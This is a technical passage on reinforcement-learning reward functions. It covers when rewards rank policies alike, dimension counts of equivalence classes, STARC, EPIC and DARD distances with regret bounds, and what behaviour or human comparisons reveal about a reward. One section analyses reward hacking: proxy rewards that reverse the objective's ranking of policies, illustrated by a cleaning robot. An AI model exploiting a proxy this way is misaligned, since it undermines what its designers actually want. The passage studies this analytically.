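In the corridor, for example, we could choose new values of 3 for state 1 and 7 for state 2, keeping 0 for state 3 because the episode ends there. Let staying have a shortfall of 2 in state 1 and 100 in state 2. With γ = 0.9, the recipe gives these rewards:

| Step | New reward | Value of the action |
|---|---|---|
| Forward from 1 to 2 | 3 − 6.3 = −3.3 | 3 |
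| Stay in 1 | 3 − 2.7 − 2 = −1.7 | 1 |
| Forward from 2 to 3 | 7 − 0 = 7 | 7 |
| Stay in 2 | 7 − 6.3 − 100 = −99.3 | −93 |

Going forward is still optimal in both states, even though staying in state 1 has a higher immediate reward. Anyone who read this reward would suspect that the designer thought staying in state 2 was dangerous. An agent that has learned the optimal policy never stays there, so someone who saw only its behaviour would have no reason to suspect this.

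Shortfalls also make it easier to compare the two theorems. Shaping changes the values of states but not the shortfalls, redistribution changes neither, and scaling multiplies every shortfall by the same number. So two rewards that rank all policies alike have proportional shortfalls. Conversely, two rewards with proportional shortfalls rank all policies alike, because Skalse and colleagues prove that the optimal advantages determine a reward up to shaping and redistribution. The set of optimal policies, however, depends only on which shortfalls are zero.

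In the corridor, the original shortfalls for staying are 0.9 and 1. Replacing the bonus of 10 on arrival with a reward of −1 per step makes them 0.81 and 0.9, which have the same ratio. The penalty for staying put makes them 1.9 and 2, and the reward in the table makes them 2 and 100. As long as going forward is best in both states, the ratio of the two shortfalls determines the entire ranking of policies.

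### How many numbers the ranking leaves free

The corridor is too small to show how large these classes can be, so consider an environment with 10 states, 4 actions and no terminal states. A reward function assigns a number to each combination of state, action and next state, so here it consists of 10 × 4 × 10 = 400 numbers and can be treated as a point in 400-dimensional space. The dimension of a class is the number of independent directions in which we can change the reward without leaving the class. The theorems above come from the papers, but the counts below are arithmetic from the definitions, not published results.

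Shaping and scaling together span 11 dimensions. Shaping contributes 10, because a potential Φ assigns one number to each of the 10 states and different potentials give different shaping rewards. They differ because the shaping reward for a step from s back to s is (γ − 1)Φ(s), which determines Φ(s). Scaling adds one more dimension, unless the reward is only a shaping term.

**Redistribution** has many more dimensions. There are 40 state-action pairs, each with 10 rewards, one for each next state. Redistribution has to preserve one weighted average of the 10, so 9 of them can be chosen freely, which gives 40 × 9 = 360 dimensions.

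We can add the 360 dimensions of redistribution to the 10 of shaping only if no direction is in both. If a shaping reward were also a redistribution of zero, its expected value would be zero for every state and action, so Φ(s) would always equal γE[Φ(S′)]. In the state where |Φ| is largest, |Φ| would then be at most γ times itself. Since γ < 1, Φ would have to be zero everywhere. The two therefore don't overlap, and together they have 370 dimensions. Scaling adds one more, so the policy-order class of a reward has 371.

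The exception is a *trivial* reward, under which all policies are equally good. Multiplying it by a positive number gives a reward that shaping and redistribution can already produce, so its class has only 370 dimensions. For all other rewards, scaling by positive numbers covers only half of a 371-dimensional space, but that half still has 371 dimensions.

The ranking of all policies therefore determines only 400 − 371 = 29 of the 400 dimensions. We can check this by counting shortfalls. If each state has one optimal action, the other 3 actions in each of the 10 states have positive shortfalls, 30 in total. The ranking determines these shortfalls up to a common scale, which leaves 29 dimensions.

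For n states and m actions, the same argument gives n(m − 1) − 1 dimensions out of n²m. With 100 states and 4 actions, the ranking determines 299 of the 40,000 dimensions, or less than 1%. A learner with access to the reward function has all 40,000 numbers, but most of the information in them doesn't affect how it should rank its options.

These counts assume finite sets of states and actions. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) extends earlier results on identifying rewards to much more general spaces, including infinite ones, for tasks with a fixed number of steps and agents that get a bonus for acting randomly.

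### How many sets of optimal policies there are

The classes of rewards with the same optimal policies are even larger. Suppose again that each state has one optimal action. With the recipe, we can choose 10 values for ψ and 30 positive shortfalls, and redistribution adds the usual 360 dimensions. The total is 400, the same as for the whole reward space, so we can change any of a reward's 400 numbers by a small enough amount without changing the optimal policy.

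There is one such region for each deterministic policy, that is, for each choice of a single best action in every state. With 4 actions in each of 10 states, that makes 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 regions. None is empty, because a reward of 0 for the actions a policy takes and −1 for all others lies in that policy's region.

Each region is also convex, meaning that it contains the average of any two rewards in it. If a policy is the only optimal one under two rewards, every deviation from it has a negative advantage under both. For a fixed policy, a deviation's advantage under the average reward is the average of its advantages under the two rewards, so it is also negative.

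Some rewards lie outside all these regions because two or more actions tie for best in some state. Each state has 15 possible non-empty sets of best actions, so there are 15¹⁰, or about 577 billion, optimal-policy classes in all. Each extra optimal action sets one shortfall to zero, which removes a dimension, so the classes with ties have no volume, much as a line has no area. A reward drawn at random from a continuous distribution would therefore almost certainly fall into one of the 1,048,576 regions.

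Learning which region a reward belongs to therefore gives at most 20 bits of information, 2 for each state. Learning the policy order gives far more, because it determines 29 continuous quantities. Each region contains infinitely many policy-order classes.

If only one action in the whole environment is suboptimal, the two kinds of class are the same, because changing that action's shortfall has the same effect on the ranking as changing the scale. An environment with one state and two actions has at most one suboptimal action, so the two kinds of class are always the same there, as noted in the first section.

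### Steps the agent can't take and states it can't reach

Many of the free dimensions may belong to rewards that the agent can never receive. Skalse and colleagues call a transition *impossible* if taking the action in the starting state has no chance of leading to the next state. The reward for an impossible transition doesn't affect the expected reward, so redistribution can change it to any value.

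If each action in our example can lead to only 3 of the 10 states, there are 40 × 3 = 120 possible transitions and 280 impossible ones. Among the 120 rewards the agent could receive, redistribution has 40 × 2 = 80 dimensions, and with shaping and scaling the class has 91. If the environment is deterministic, each action leads to one state, so only 40 transitions are possible. Redistribution then can't change any reward the agent might receive, and the class has 11 dimensions among those rewards. The other 360 dimensions only change rewards for transitions that never happen.

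The better measure is 371 if we want to reconstruct the designer's reward function, which means accounting for all 400 of its numbers, and 11 if we only care about this environment, where 360 of those numbers don't matter. The ranking determines the same 29 dimensions in both cases.

An agent can't get to an *unreachable* state from any starting state, so nothing that would happen there affects its expected return. Skalse and Abate assume that there are no such states, and say that we can remove any that exist. If we keep them, the policy-order class grows. Suppose the agent can't reach 2 of the 10 states. The 80 rewards for steps out of those two states can then take any value, which gives the class 80 dimensions. In the other eight states, redistribution adds 32 × 9 = 288 dimensions and shaping adds 8. Scaling adds one more, so the class has 377 dimensions, and the ranking of policies determines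 the other 23.

Without the assumption that the agent can reach every state, two rewards could rank all policies in the same order but have different optimal policies, because an optimal policy must take the best action even in states the agent can't reach. The assumption also means two rewards that rank policies alike for one distribution of starting states do so for every other distribution from which the agent can reach all the states.

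An agent may also be able to reach a state but never go there because another option is better. Suppose the corridor has a side room off state 1, where the agent can stay or return to state 1, and none of these moves has a reward. The best policy never enters the room. If the designer then adds a reward of 5 for every step spent in the room, staying there for ever is worth 50, so entering from state 1 is worth 45, compared with 9 for going forward. To keep the agent out, she must set the reward for entering below −36.

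With that change, an agent that starts in the corridor behaves as before, but an agent that starts in the room now stays there instead of leaving. Skalse and colleagues describe this case with a more general version of the optimality-preserving transformation, which requires the optimal actions to stay the same only in states that the optimal policies visit. The rewards in the other states can vary almost freely, as long as the rewards on the steps into them offset any increase in their value.

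### Rewards that depend on less

Many researchers write rewards as R(s, a), or even as R(s), the reward for being in a state. According to Skalse and colleagues, the choice is mostly a formality when a designer is modelling a task, since she can add states to record whatever the reward depends on. But it matters when we are trying to infer an unknown reward. If we assume that the reward depends only on the state and action, we rule out a designer who rewards the same action in the same state differently depending on whether it succeeds, and this shrinks the class without new evidence.

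If the reward is written as R(s, a), a reward function in our example has 40 numbers. Redistribution on its own is no longer possible, because the reward doesn't depend on the next state. The two crossing rewards become the same, 8 for crossing.

The shaping term γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) depends on the next state, so Skalse and colleagues point out that we can't generally use every potential when the reward must be a function of s and a alone. We can in a deterministic environment, because the state and action determine the next state. If the next state is random, the shaping term may not be a function of s and a alone. But we can follow shaping with redistribution and replace the term with its average over next states, γE[Φ(S′)] − Φ(s), which is such a function and has the same effect on the ranking. All 10 dimensions of shaping therefore remain in this averaged form. With scaling, the class has 11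 dimensions out of 40, and the ranking again determines the other 29.

A reward of the form R(s) has only 10 numbers, one for each state. An averaged shaping term must therefore be the same for all 4 actions in a state, so E[Φ(S′)] can't depend on the action. This gives 3 equations for each state, or 30 equations for 10 unknown potentials. Constant potentials always satisfy them, and for almost all transition probabilities no other potentials do. The class then has just 2 dimensions, one for adding a constant and one for scaling.

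| Rewards we count | Total | Dimensions of the policy-order class | Dimensions the ranking determines |
|---|---|---|---|
| R(s, a, s′), all transitions | 400 | 371 | 29 |
| R(s, a, s′), 3 possible next states per action, possible transitions only | 120 | 91 | 29 |
| R(s, a, s′), deterministic, possible transitions only | 40 | 11 | 29 |
| R(s, a, s′), 2 unreachable states | 400 | 377 | 23 |
| R(s, a) | 40 | 11 | 29 |
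| R(s), in almost all environments | 10 | 2 | 8 |

There are still 4¹⁰ optimal-policy regions for R(s, a), because the reward that gives 0 for a policy's chosen actions and −1 for all others has this form. For R(s), 4¹⁰ is only an upper limit. For example, if two actions in a state have the same next-state probabilities, they always tie under R(s), so neither can be the only optimal action.

Ordinary environments can be exceptions to the last row. Suppose the 10 states are rooms in a ring, numbered in order, and every action moves the agent one room clockwise or anticlockwise. The agent then always alternates between even and odd rooms. For any given starting room, adding 1.9 to the reward for every even room and subtracting 1.9 for every odd one therefore changes every policy's return by the same amount. The class has 3 dimensions instead of 2, and nobody could tell from behaviour in the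 ring whether the designer prefers even rooms.

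## How can two rewards be compared once irrelevant differences are ignored?

Euclidean distance is a poor way to compare rewards because two rewards can differ greatly in their numerical values and still rank all policies in the same order. If R is the original corridor reward, R and 100R rank policies identically but are 990 apart. The distance between 0.01R and −0.01R is only 0.2, even though they rank policies in opposite orders.

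*STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) compares rewards by first replacing each one with a standard representative of its equivalence class, a step called canonicalisation.

### One representative for each class

The simplest of their formulas is

c(R)(s, a, s′) = E[ R(s, a, S′) − V^π(s) + γV^π(S′) ]

where the average is over the next state S′. It works as follows:

1. Pick any policy π, and use the same one for every reward.
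2. Compute the values V^π under the reward R.
3. Shape R with V^π as the potential. If someone has already shaped R with a potential Φ, its values are lower by Φ, so this step removes exactly what the earlier shaping added.
4. Average the result over the next states, which removes any successor-state redistribution.

The expected value of R + γV^π is Q^π, so c(R) is the advantage of each action under π. Shaping and redistribution leave advantages unchanged, so two rewards that differ only in these ways have the same representative. The converse holds because each reward differs from its representative only by shaping and redistribution.

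We can try this on the original corridor reward and its two shaped versions, with "always go forward" as the policy.

| Reward | V(1), V(2) | Forward from 1 | Stay in 1 | Forward from 2 | Stay in 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9, 10 | 0 − 9 + 9 = 0 | 0 − 9 + 8.1 = −0.9 | 10 − 10 + 0 = 0 | 0 − 10 + 9 = −1 |
| Φ = (9, 10, 0) | 0, 0 | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | −1 |
| Φ = (0, 5, 0) | 9, 5 | 4.5 − 9 + 4.5 = 0 | 0 − 9 + 8.1 = −0.9 | 5 − 5 + 0 = 0 | −0.5 − 5 + 4.5 = −1 |

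All three give 0, −0.9, 0 and −1. The two rewards for crossing the stream also become the same when the policy is "always cross", giving 0 for crossing and −3 for turning back.

The representative looks like "avoid delay" only because of the policy we picked. If we had picked "always stay", all three corridor rewards would have become 0, 0, 10 and 0, which looks like "reach the end". So we can't infer the designer's intent from the representative, and canonicalisation also removes the differences in how the rewards were written, which might have been a clue.

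Jenner and colleagues pick a representative without using a policy. They define the divergence of a reward at a state as the total reward on steps out of the state minus γ times the total on steps into it, optionally weighting some steps more heavily. They prove that each class of rewards related by shaping contains exactly one reward whose divergence is zero everywhere, and that this reward has the smallest Euclidean length in the class. In the corridor, with equal weights and the potential of state 3 held at 0, this reward is about 0.09, −0.88, 0.18 and −0.98. Its squares sum to 1.77, compared with 1.81 for the representative in the table and 100 for the original reward.

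### Policies as points and rewards as directions

Canonicalisation doesn't remove differences of scale. For example, a reward of −1 per step has a representative that is 0.9 times the one in the table. A STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison) distance therefore divides each representative by its length, then measures the distance between the results. Skalse and colleagues allow many ways of measuring length and distance. If both are Euclidean, the STARC distance ranges from 0 for rewards that rank all policies alike to 2 for opposite rewards.

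We can draw what this measures by plotting each policy as a point (x, y). Suppose the agent starts in state 1. Let x be the number of times it stays in state 1, counting a stay after t steps as 0.9^t, and let y be the same count for state 2. An agent that always goes forward is at (0, 0). One that never leaves state 1 is at (10, 0), because 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. One that moves to state 2 and stays there is at (0, 9). Every other policy is in the triangle with these three points as corners.

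The original reward gives a policy at (x, y) an expected return of

9 − 0.9x − y

so the canonical numbers are the costs of each kind of delay. We can think of the reward as an arrow in the plane of the triangle, pointing in the direction in which the return rises fastest. Shaping and redistribution don't affect the arrow, and scaling changes its length but not its direction. Two rewards rank all policies alike if their arrows point the same way.

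In a larger environment, a policy's coordinates are its discounted counts for every possible step. With n states and m actions, the policies fill a flat-sided region of n(m − 1) dimensions. For 10 states and 4 actions, that is 30 dimensions. Describing a direction in 30 dimensions takes 29 numbers, which matches the earlier count of what the policy ranking determines.

### Bounds on regret

A useful distance should measure how much harm training on the wrong reward could do. Suppose a learner trained on R₂ replaces policy π₁ with π₂, which scores at least as high under R₂. Its *regret* under R₁ is the return it loses, J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂). We can express this as a share of R₁'s range, the difference between the best and worst possible returns under R₁.

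A distance is *sound* if the worst such share is at most some constant U times the distance, so a small distance guarantees low regret. It is *complete* if the worst share is at least some positive constant L times the distance, so a large distance guarantees high regret in the worst case. A complete distance must also be 0 between any two rewards under which all policies are equally good. The constants U and L can depend on the environment but not on the two rewards.

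The table compares four rewards with the original corridor reward, which has a range of 9. The last column gives the worst regret under the original reward.

| Reward | Canonical numbers for staying in 1 and 2 | Angle from the original | STARC distance | Worst regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 for every step | −0.81, −0.9 | 0° | 0 | 0 |
| Original, with a penalty of 1 for staying | −1.9, −2 | 1.5° | 0.03 | 5% |
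| Shortfalls of 2 and 100 | −2, −100 | 41° | 0.70 | 98% |
| Original, with the sign reversed | 0.9, 1 | 180° | 2 | 100% |

The regret is 98% even though going forward is also the best policy under that reward. The reward penalizes hesitation in state 2 so heavily that an agent that never leaves state 1 scores higher than one that usually goes forward but sometimes hesitates in state 2. A learner that switched from usually going forward to never leaving state 1 would lose 8.8 of the 9 available. Regret here covers every change that training might make, including those that end far from the optimum.

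Skalse and colleagues prove that all STARC distances are sound and complete, and the reason can be seen from the picture. Let θ be the angle between the two arrows, and suppose it is less than 90°. Training moves the policy from one point of the region to another. If the new point is no worse under R₂, the loss under R₁ is at most the length of R₁'s arrow times the length of the move times sin θ. The region is bounded, which limits the length of any move and gives the upper bound. The region has some thickness in every direction, so a move of some fixed length is possible in the worst direction, which gives the lower bound. At 90° or more, the learner can move directly against R₁'s arrow without doing worse under R₂, so both the regret and the distance are large.

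They also prove that any two sound and complete distances are within constant factors of each other. In this sense, no other such distance can improve much on STARC, although the factors can matter in practice.

### EPIC and DARD

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, had already proposed a distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which needs no knowledge of the transition probabilities. Its canonical form is

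C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[ γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′) ]

where S and S′ are independent random states and A is a random action, all from distributions that the user chooses. If shaping raises Φ(s) by 1, it lowers the reward for this step by 1, but it also lowers the average reward for leaving s by 1, and the two changes cancel. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) works out what is left of the shaping: γE[Φ(S)] − γE[Φ(S′)], which is zero when S and S′ have the same distribution.

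EPIC then computes the correlation ρ between two canonical rewards over steps drawn from a chosen distribution, called the coverage distribution. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which ranges from 0 to 1. Shaping and scale don't affect it, but redistribution does, so the distance between the two rewards for crossing the stream is greater than zero. This is reasonable if the agent might later meet a stream where the chance of success isn't 0.8.

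Gleave and colleagues illustrate this with two rewards on a 3 × 3 grid. Both have the same best policy if moves always succeed. If the agent can slip, the best policy under one of them takes a detour with a penalty of 1 to avoid risking a penalty of 4. The EPIC distance between the rewards is 0.27, but someone who only watched trained agents on the non-slippery grid might think they were equivalent.

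They also prove that using one reward's optimal policy in place of the other's causes regret of at most 16K/(1 − γ) times the size of the reward times the distance. K is larger when the coverage distribution is a worse match for the steps that the optimal policies take. With uniform coverage, 10 states, 4 actions and γ = 0.9, K can be as large as 400, which makes the bound 64,000 times the size of the reward times the distance.

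In a maze where a point must get round a wall to reach a goal, the EPIC distance predicted training results well. Gleave and colleagues used steps taken at random to measure the distance between each of four learned rewards and the true one. Two rewards had distances of 0.04 and 0.07, and agents trained on them averaged returns of −5.5 and −5.6, close to the −5.2 of agents trained on the true reward. The other two had distances of 0.57 and 0.78, and agents trained on them averaged −27 and −31.

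But one reward was designed to fool the method. It matches the true reward except near a distant "mirage" that gives more reward than the goal. Random steps rarely reach it, so the measured distance between the two rewards was only 0.02, even though agents trained on the designed reward had a return of −30. When the method used steps from both random and expert behaviour, the distance rose to 0.40.

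Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, also found that EPIC's averages include rewards for impossible steps, such as a robot teleporting across a room, because they pair up arbitrary states. Training data contains no such steps, so a learned reward function's values for them are unreliable. DARD (Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance) therefore samples the next states in these averages from a model of the environment.

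In a task where an agent steers between bouncing balls, a learned reward that trained agents well had an EPIC distance of 0.69 from the true reward and a DARD distance of 0.03. In a task with a simulated robot arm, a reward that produced an average return of 33 had a slightly smaller EPIC distance from the true reward (0.165) than one that produced 82 (0.182). The DARD distances were in the correct order, but only slightly apart (0.064 for the first reward and 0.050 for the second). Wulfe and colleagues warn that DARD works poorly where neighbouring steps all have similar rewards, as when a robot moves in very small time steps.

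Neither distance is both sound and complete. Suppose two rewards give the same enormous values to impossible steps and opposite, tiny values to possible ones. Their correlation is close to 1, so EPIC puts them close together, although they rank policies in opposite orders. DARD's averages can still include some impossible steps. Skalse and colleagues describe a loop of three states in which the action makes no difference and every possible step earns 0 under two rewards, yet the DARD distance between them isn't zero. They also point out that DARD's canonical form may not be equivalent to the reward it came from.

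They tested all three distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in random environments with 32 states and 4 actions, and measured how well each correlated with the regret of optimal policies.

| Distance | Differences it ignores | What it needs to know about the environment | Proven bounds on regret | Correlation with regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | Shaping, scale | Nothing about transition probabilities | Upper bound, relative to the size of the reward | 0.778 |
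| DARD | Shaping, scale | A model of the transitions | None | 0.782 |
| STARC | Shaping, redistribution, scale | Enough access to sample transitions | Upper and lower, relative to the range of returns | 0.856 |

The correlations also depended on how length and distance were measured. Replacing the Euclidean measure with sums of absolute values raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, and one combination of measures lowered the correlation of EPIC's canonical form to 0.052.

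Estimates from samples are less accurate. In a version of the robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a STARC distance of 0.90 between the true reward and a shaped copy of it, although the correct distance is 0. For the reversed reward, they estimated 1.71 instead of 2. The estimates put the rewards in the right order, but the copy's estimated distance alone could not have shown that it was equivalent to the true reward.

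The survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes such distances as particularly suitable when the true reward is available for comparison. Gleave and colleagues note that the true reward is rarely available outside benchmarks. A learner that has only its designer's proxy can compute the proxy's distance from other candidate rewards, but not from the designer's objective.

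### When a proxy outside the class is safe

We might hope that a proxy doesn't need to be in the same policy-order class as the objective, as long as it never reverses the objective's ranking of two policies. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call two rewards *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in strictly opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable, and improving a policy according to one never makes it worse according to the other. One reward may still treat two policies as equal when the other doesn't.

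"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and 0 for the kitchen is unhackable if the robot simply chooses which rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

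The first proxy is no longer safe if the robot can randomise. Cleaning only the attic half the time, and nothing otherwise, has an expected proxy reward of 0.5 and an expected value of 0.5 to the owner. Cleaning only the kitchen has a lower proxy reward, 0, but a higher value to the owner, 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this happens in every finite environment. If the set of policies contains an open set (roughly, all small variations of some policy), then two unhackable rewards must rank all the policies in the set identically, unless one of the rewards gives them all the same return. This is because if two arrows point in different directions, some small change to the policy raises one return and lowers the other.

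The condition holds for the set of all policies that randomise freely. It also holds for the set of policies whose return is within any fixed margin of the best, and for the set of nearly deterministic policies, so ruling out bad or very random policies doesn't help.

The opposite holds for a finite set of policies. As long as the set contains two policies with different visit counts, every reward has an unhackable partner that ranks the policies differently without making them all equal. The corridor has only three deterministic policies that behave differently from state 1. The penalty for staying breaks only the tie between the two that never arrive, so the original and penalised rewards never rank two of these policies in opposite orders.

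Another policy stays in state 1 with probability 0.996 at each step and otherwise goes forward. Its return under the original reward is 0.35, which is better than never arriving. With the penalty, its return is −9.27, which is worse than the −9 for staying in state 2 for ever.

The theorem shows only that a bad swap exists, not that training is likely to make it. Skalse and colleagues concede that their definition is arguably too strict, since it counts policies a learner would almost never come across. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls it "clearly too restrictive" and argues that a definition should separate reasonable proxies from rewards unrelated to the objective. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) keeps the definition but applies it to just two policies, a reference policy and the best policy for the learned reward. It therefore proves only that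 the learned and true rewards don't rank those two policies in opposite orders.

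## How much of a reward can be recovered from behaviour or from comparisons?

An observer can try to infer an agent's reward function from the agent's choices, or from people's judgements of what the agent did. Suppose she knows the transition probabilities and the discount factor, and can collect as much data as she likes. Anything she still can't work out about the reward function then can't be inferred from that kind of data.

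### Optimal behaviour

In the 2000 paper that made inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) a formal problem, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell noted that a reward of 0 everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because every policy is optimal under it. An agent that always goes forward in the corridor might be rewarded for reaching the end, or its reward might be 0 everywhere.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) recount in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that Ng and Russell described all the rewards that fit an optimal policy when the reward depends only on the state. Every action in a state then earns the same immediate reward, so the agent's action is optimal if it leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those the other actions lead to. This gives one linear inequality for each alternative action, and the zero reward satisfies them all. Ng and Russell then picked the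 reward that separates the observed policy most clearly from its alternatives. This preference rules out the zero reward, even though that reward fits the data perfectly.

Another way to rule it out is to assume that the agent takes each optimal action some of the time. An agent with no preferences would then sometimes stay put. Under this assumption, Skalse and colleagues prove that the observer can identify the reward up to an optimality-preserving transformation, meaning any change that keeps the same actions optimal in every state. Skalse and Abate add that the observer cannot learn this much under any other rule for choosing between tied actions.

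Even then she learns very little. In the corridor, she learns only that staying is worse than going forward in both states, not by how much.

### What an agent's mistakes reveal

An observer can learn more about the reward from an agent that sometimes makes mistakes than from one that never does, if the mistakes follow a known pattern. For example, a *Boltzmann-rational* agent takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(βA(s, a)), where A is the optimal advantage and β is positive. The lower β is, the more random the agent's choices are.

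In the corridor, the advantage of staying is −0.9 in state 1 and −1 in state 2, so a Boltzmann-rational agent with β = 1 stays 29% of the time in state 1 and 27% in state 2. The observer recovers exactly 0.9 and 1 by taking the logarithm of the odds of going forward.

A *maximum-causal-entropy* agent is noisy for a different reason. At every step it receives a bonus of λ times the entropy of its choice, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), which is larger when the choice is less predictable. If f(s, a) is the reward, three equations describe the agent:

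Q(s, a) = f(s, a) + γE[V(S′)]

V(s) = λ log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/λ)

π(a|s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/λ)

The sum in the second equation is over actions. V is a "soft" version of the optimal value and approaches it as λ goes to zero. A Boltzmann-rational agent judges each action as if it would act optimally from then on, whereas this agent allows for its own future noise and the bonuses that come with it.

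Given enough time, the observer can estimate π by counting how often the agent chooses each action in each state. What she can infer from π is the subject of the main theorem by Cao and colleagues. Take any policy that gives every action a positive probability, and choose any number v(s) for each state. Then exactly one reward function produces that policy and has v as its soft value function:

f(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(S′)]

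At most one reward can produce v and π, because the formula is the third equation above, rearranged, with v in place of V. To check that this reward does produce them, we substitute it into the second equation, and the right-hand side becomes v(s) + λ log Σ π(a|s). The probabilities sum to 1, so this equals v(s), and v is a solution.

To see that there is no other solution, suppose V is one and let g = (V − v)/λ. The second equation then becomes

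exp(g(s)) = Σ π(a|s) exp(γE[g(S′)])

In the state where g is smallest, the right-hand side is an average of numbers that are all at least exp(γ min g). So min g ≥ γ min g, and since γ is below 1, min g can't be negative. The same argument in the state where g is largest shows that max g can't be positive. Therefore g is zero everywhere and V = v.

Cao and colleagues also count the unknowns. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state sum to 1. That leaves n numbers undetermined, one value v(s) for each state.

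For 10 states and 4 actions, the policy determines 30 of the reward's 40 numbers, while the ranking of all policies determines 29. The extra number is the reward's scale. The observer can recover it only because she is assumed to know λ, since doubling the reward and λ together doesn't change the agent's behaviour.

### A commuter with one free number

A commuter travels by train on 80% of days and by bus on the other 20%. We can model her as an agent with one state and two actions, where λ = 1 and γ = 0.9. The expected next value is then v, so the formula gives log 0.8 + 0.1v for the train and log 0.2 + 0.1v for the bus.

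With v = 0, the rewards are −0.22 for the train and −1.61 for the alternative, so she dislikes both. With v = 20, they are 1.78 and 0.39, so she enjoys both. In both cases the train's reward is higher by log 0.8 − log 0.2 = log 4 ≈ 1.39, and this difference is all we can learn from her choices.

Setting v = 0 gives the reward log π, which fits the demonstrator's behaviour under *every* discount factor, because γ only multiplies v in the formula. We therefore can't infer from her choices how much she cares about the future. Many early IRL methods assume that a trajectory's probability rises exponentially with its total reward. Cao and colleagues point out that this treats v as constant, which implicitly assumes that the demonstrator ignores the future.

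### Returns, comparisons and lotteries

Skalse and colleagues extend this analysis to rewards of the form R(s, a, s′) and to other kinds of data. One popular way to collect such data is to show a person two trajectories and ask which is better. The person might compare complete trajectories or fragments. A fragment is a finite piece of a trajectory, and can be a single step or even empty.

The table lists what each kind of data leaves undetermined. The last column applies the paper's results to the earlier example of 10 states and 4 actions, where a reward has 400 numbers. The counts in that column hold if every transition is possible, every episode begins in the same state and each state has one best action. They are calculated from the theorems and don't appear in the paper.

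| Data | What remains undetermined | Free dimensions out of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy that sometimes takes every optimal action | Any optimality-preserving transformation | 400 |
| Noisy policy of either kind, with known noise level | Shaping and redistribution | 370 |
| Exact returns of complete trajectories | Shaping with a potential of 0 in all starting states | 9 |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in all starting states | 10 |
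| Noisy comparisons of fragments | Nothing | 0 |
| Noiseless comparisons of complete trajectories | At least shaping with the same potential in all starting states, and scale | At least 11 |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | At least scale | At least 1 |
| Choices between lotteries over complete trajectories | Shaping with the same potential in all starting states, and scale | 11 |

In other environments, rewards for impossible transitions also remain undetermined. So do rewards for unreachable transitions, unless people compare fragments that start in unreachable states.

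The biggest drop in the table is from 370 dimensions to about 10. Redistribution doesn't affect an agent's behaviour, but someone who judges a trajectory sees which outcome occurred. In the stream example, one comparison between a successful crossing and a failed one settles which the reward favours.

Shaping is harder to detect. If all episodes start in the same state s₀, shaping changes every return by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), which cancels when someone compares two trajectories. Exact returns do reveal the shaping, unless Φ(s₀) is 0.

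### Why noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones

According to the table, a person who makes mistakes is a better source of data than one who never does. The reason is the form of the mistakes. Skalse and colleagues assume that the person prefers the second of two trajectories, with returns G₁ and G₂, with probability

exp(βG₂) / (exp(βG₁) + exp(βG₂))

The logarithm of the odds is then β(G₂ − G₁). An observer who knows β and repeats each comparison often enough can recover the exact difference between the two returns. If she compares a single step with an empty fragment, whose return is 0, she gets the reward for that step, so noisy comparisons of fragments determine the reward completely.

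In the corridor, arriving in two steps is worth 9, arriving in three 8.1, and never arriving 0. A person who never makes mistakes always prefers the first to either of the others, so the observer can't tell that one gap is ten times the other. With β = 1, a noisy person picks the first over the second only 71% of the time, but picks it over the third in all but about one of every 8,100 comparisons.

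The result depends heavily on unlimited data. In the same example, estimating the larger gap at all accurately would take tens of thousands of repetitions of a single comparison. The result also depends on the exact form of the noise, as Skalse and colleagues stress. If a person gave the wrong answer 10% of the time regardless of the gap, her mistakes would reveal nothing about its size.

Knowing only the order of trajectories may not be enough to find the best policy. At the stream, crossing is worth 8 on average and turning back is worth 5, so the agent should cross. If turning back were worth 9, the agent should turn back. In both cases, success (10) ranks above turning back, which ranks above failure (0), so noiseless comparisons of the outcomes can't distinguish the two cases.

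Choices between lotteries can reveal how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another, even if the person never makes a mistake. For example, someone who prefers turning back for certain to an 80% chance of success shows that, for them, the gain from success doesn't justify a 20% risk of failure. Choices between such gambles, which von Neumann and Morgenstern studied, determine the return up to an added constant and a change of scale.

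Skalse and colleagues also prove that combining two sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each contains information the other lacks. In the example with 400 numbers, a noisy policy fixes the scale but not how reward is divided between outcomes, while lotteries fix the division but not the scale. Together they leave only the 10 dimensions of shaping undetermined. But most of the sources in the paper have similar gaps as long as the environment stays the same.

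### The same gap in economics

Economists faced this problem before machine-learning researchers did. In 1987 John Rust published a model of when to replace a bus engine, an early example of *dynamic discrete choice*. In these models, people choose repeatedly from a short list of options and consider the future when they choose. Economists estimate the models from records of people's decisions, for example to predict how people would respond to a new tax.

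In these models, every action has an extra payoff at each step that the decision-maker can see and the economist can't. She always picks the action that is best for her once this payoff is included, so her choices only look random to someone who can't see it. Economists usually assume that the hidden payoffs are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that simplifies the mathematics.

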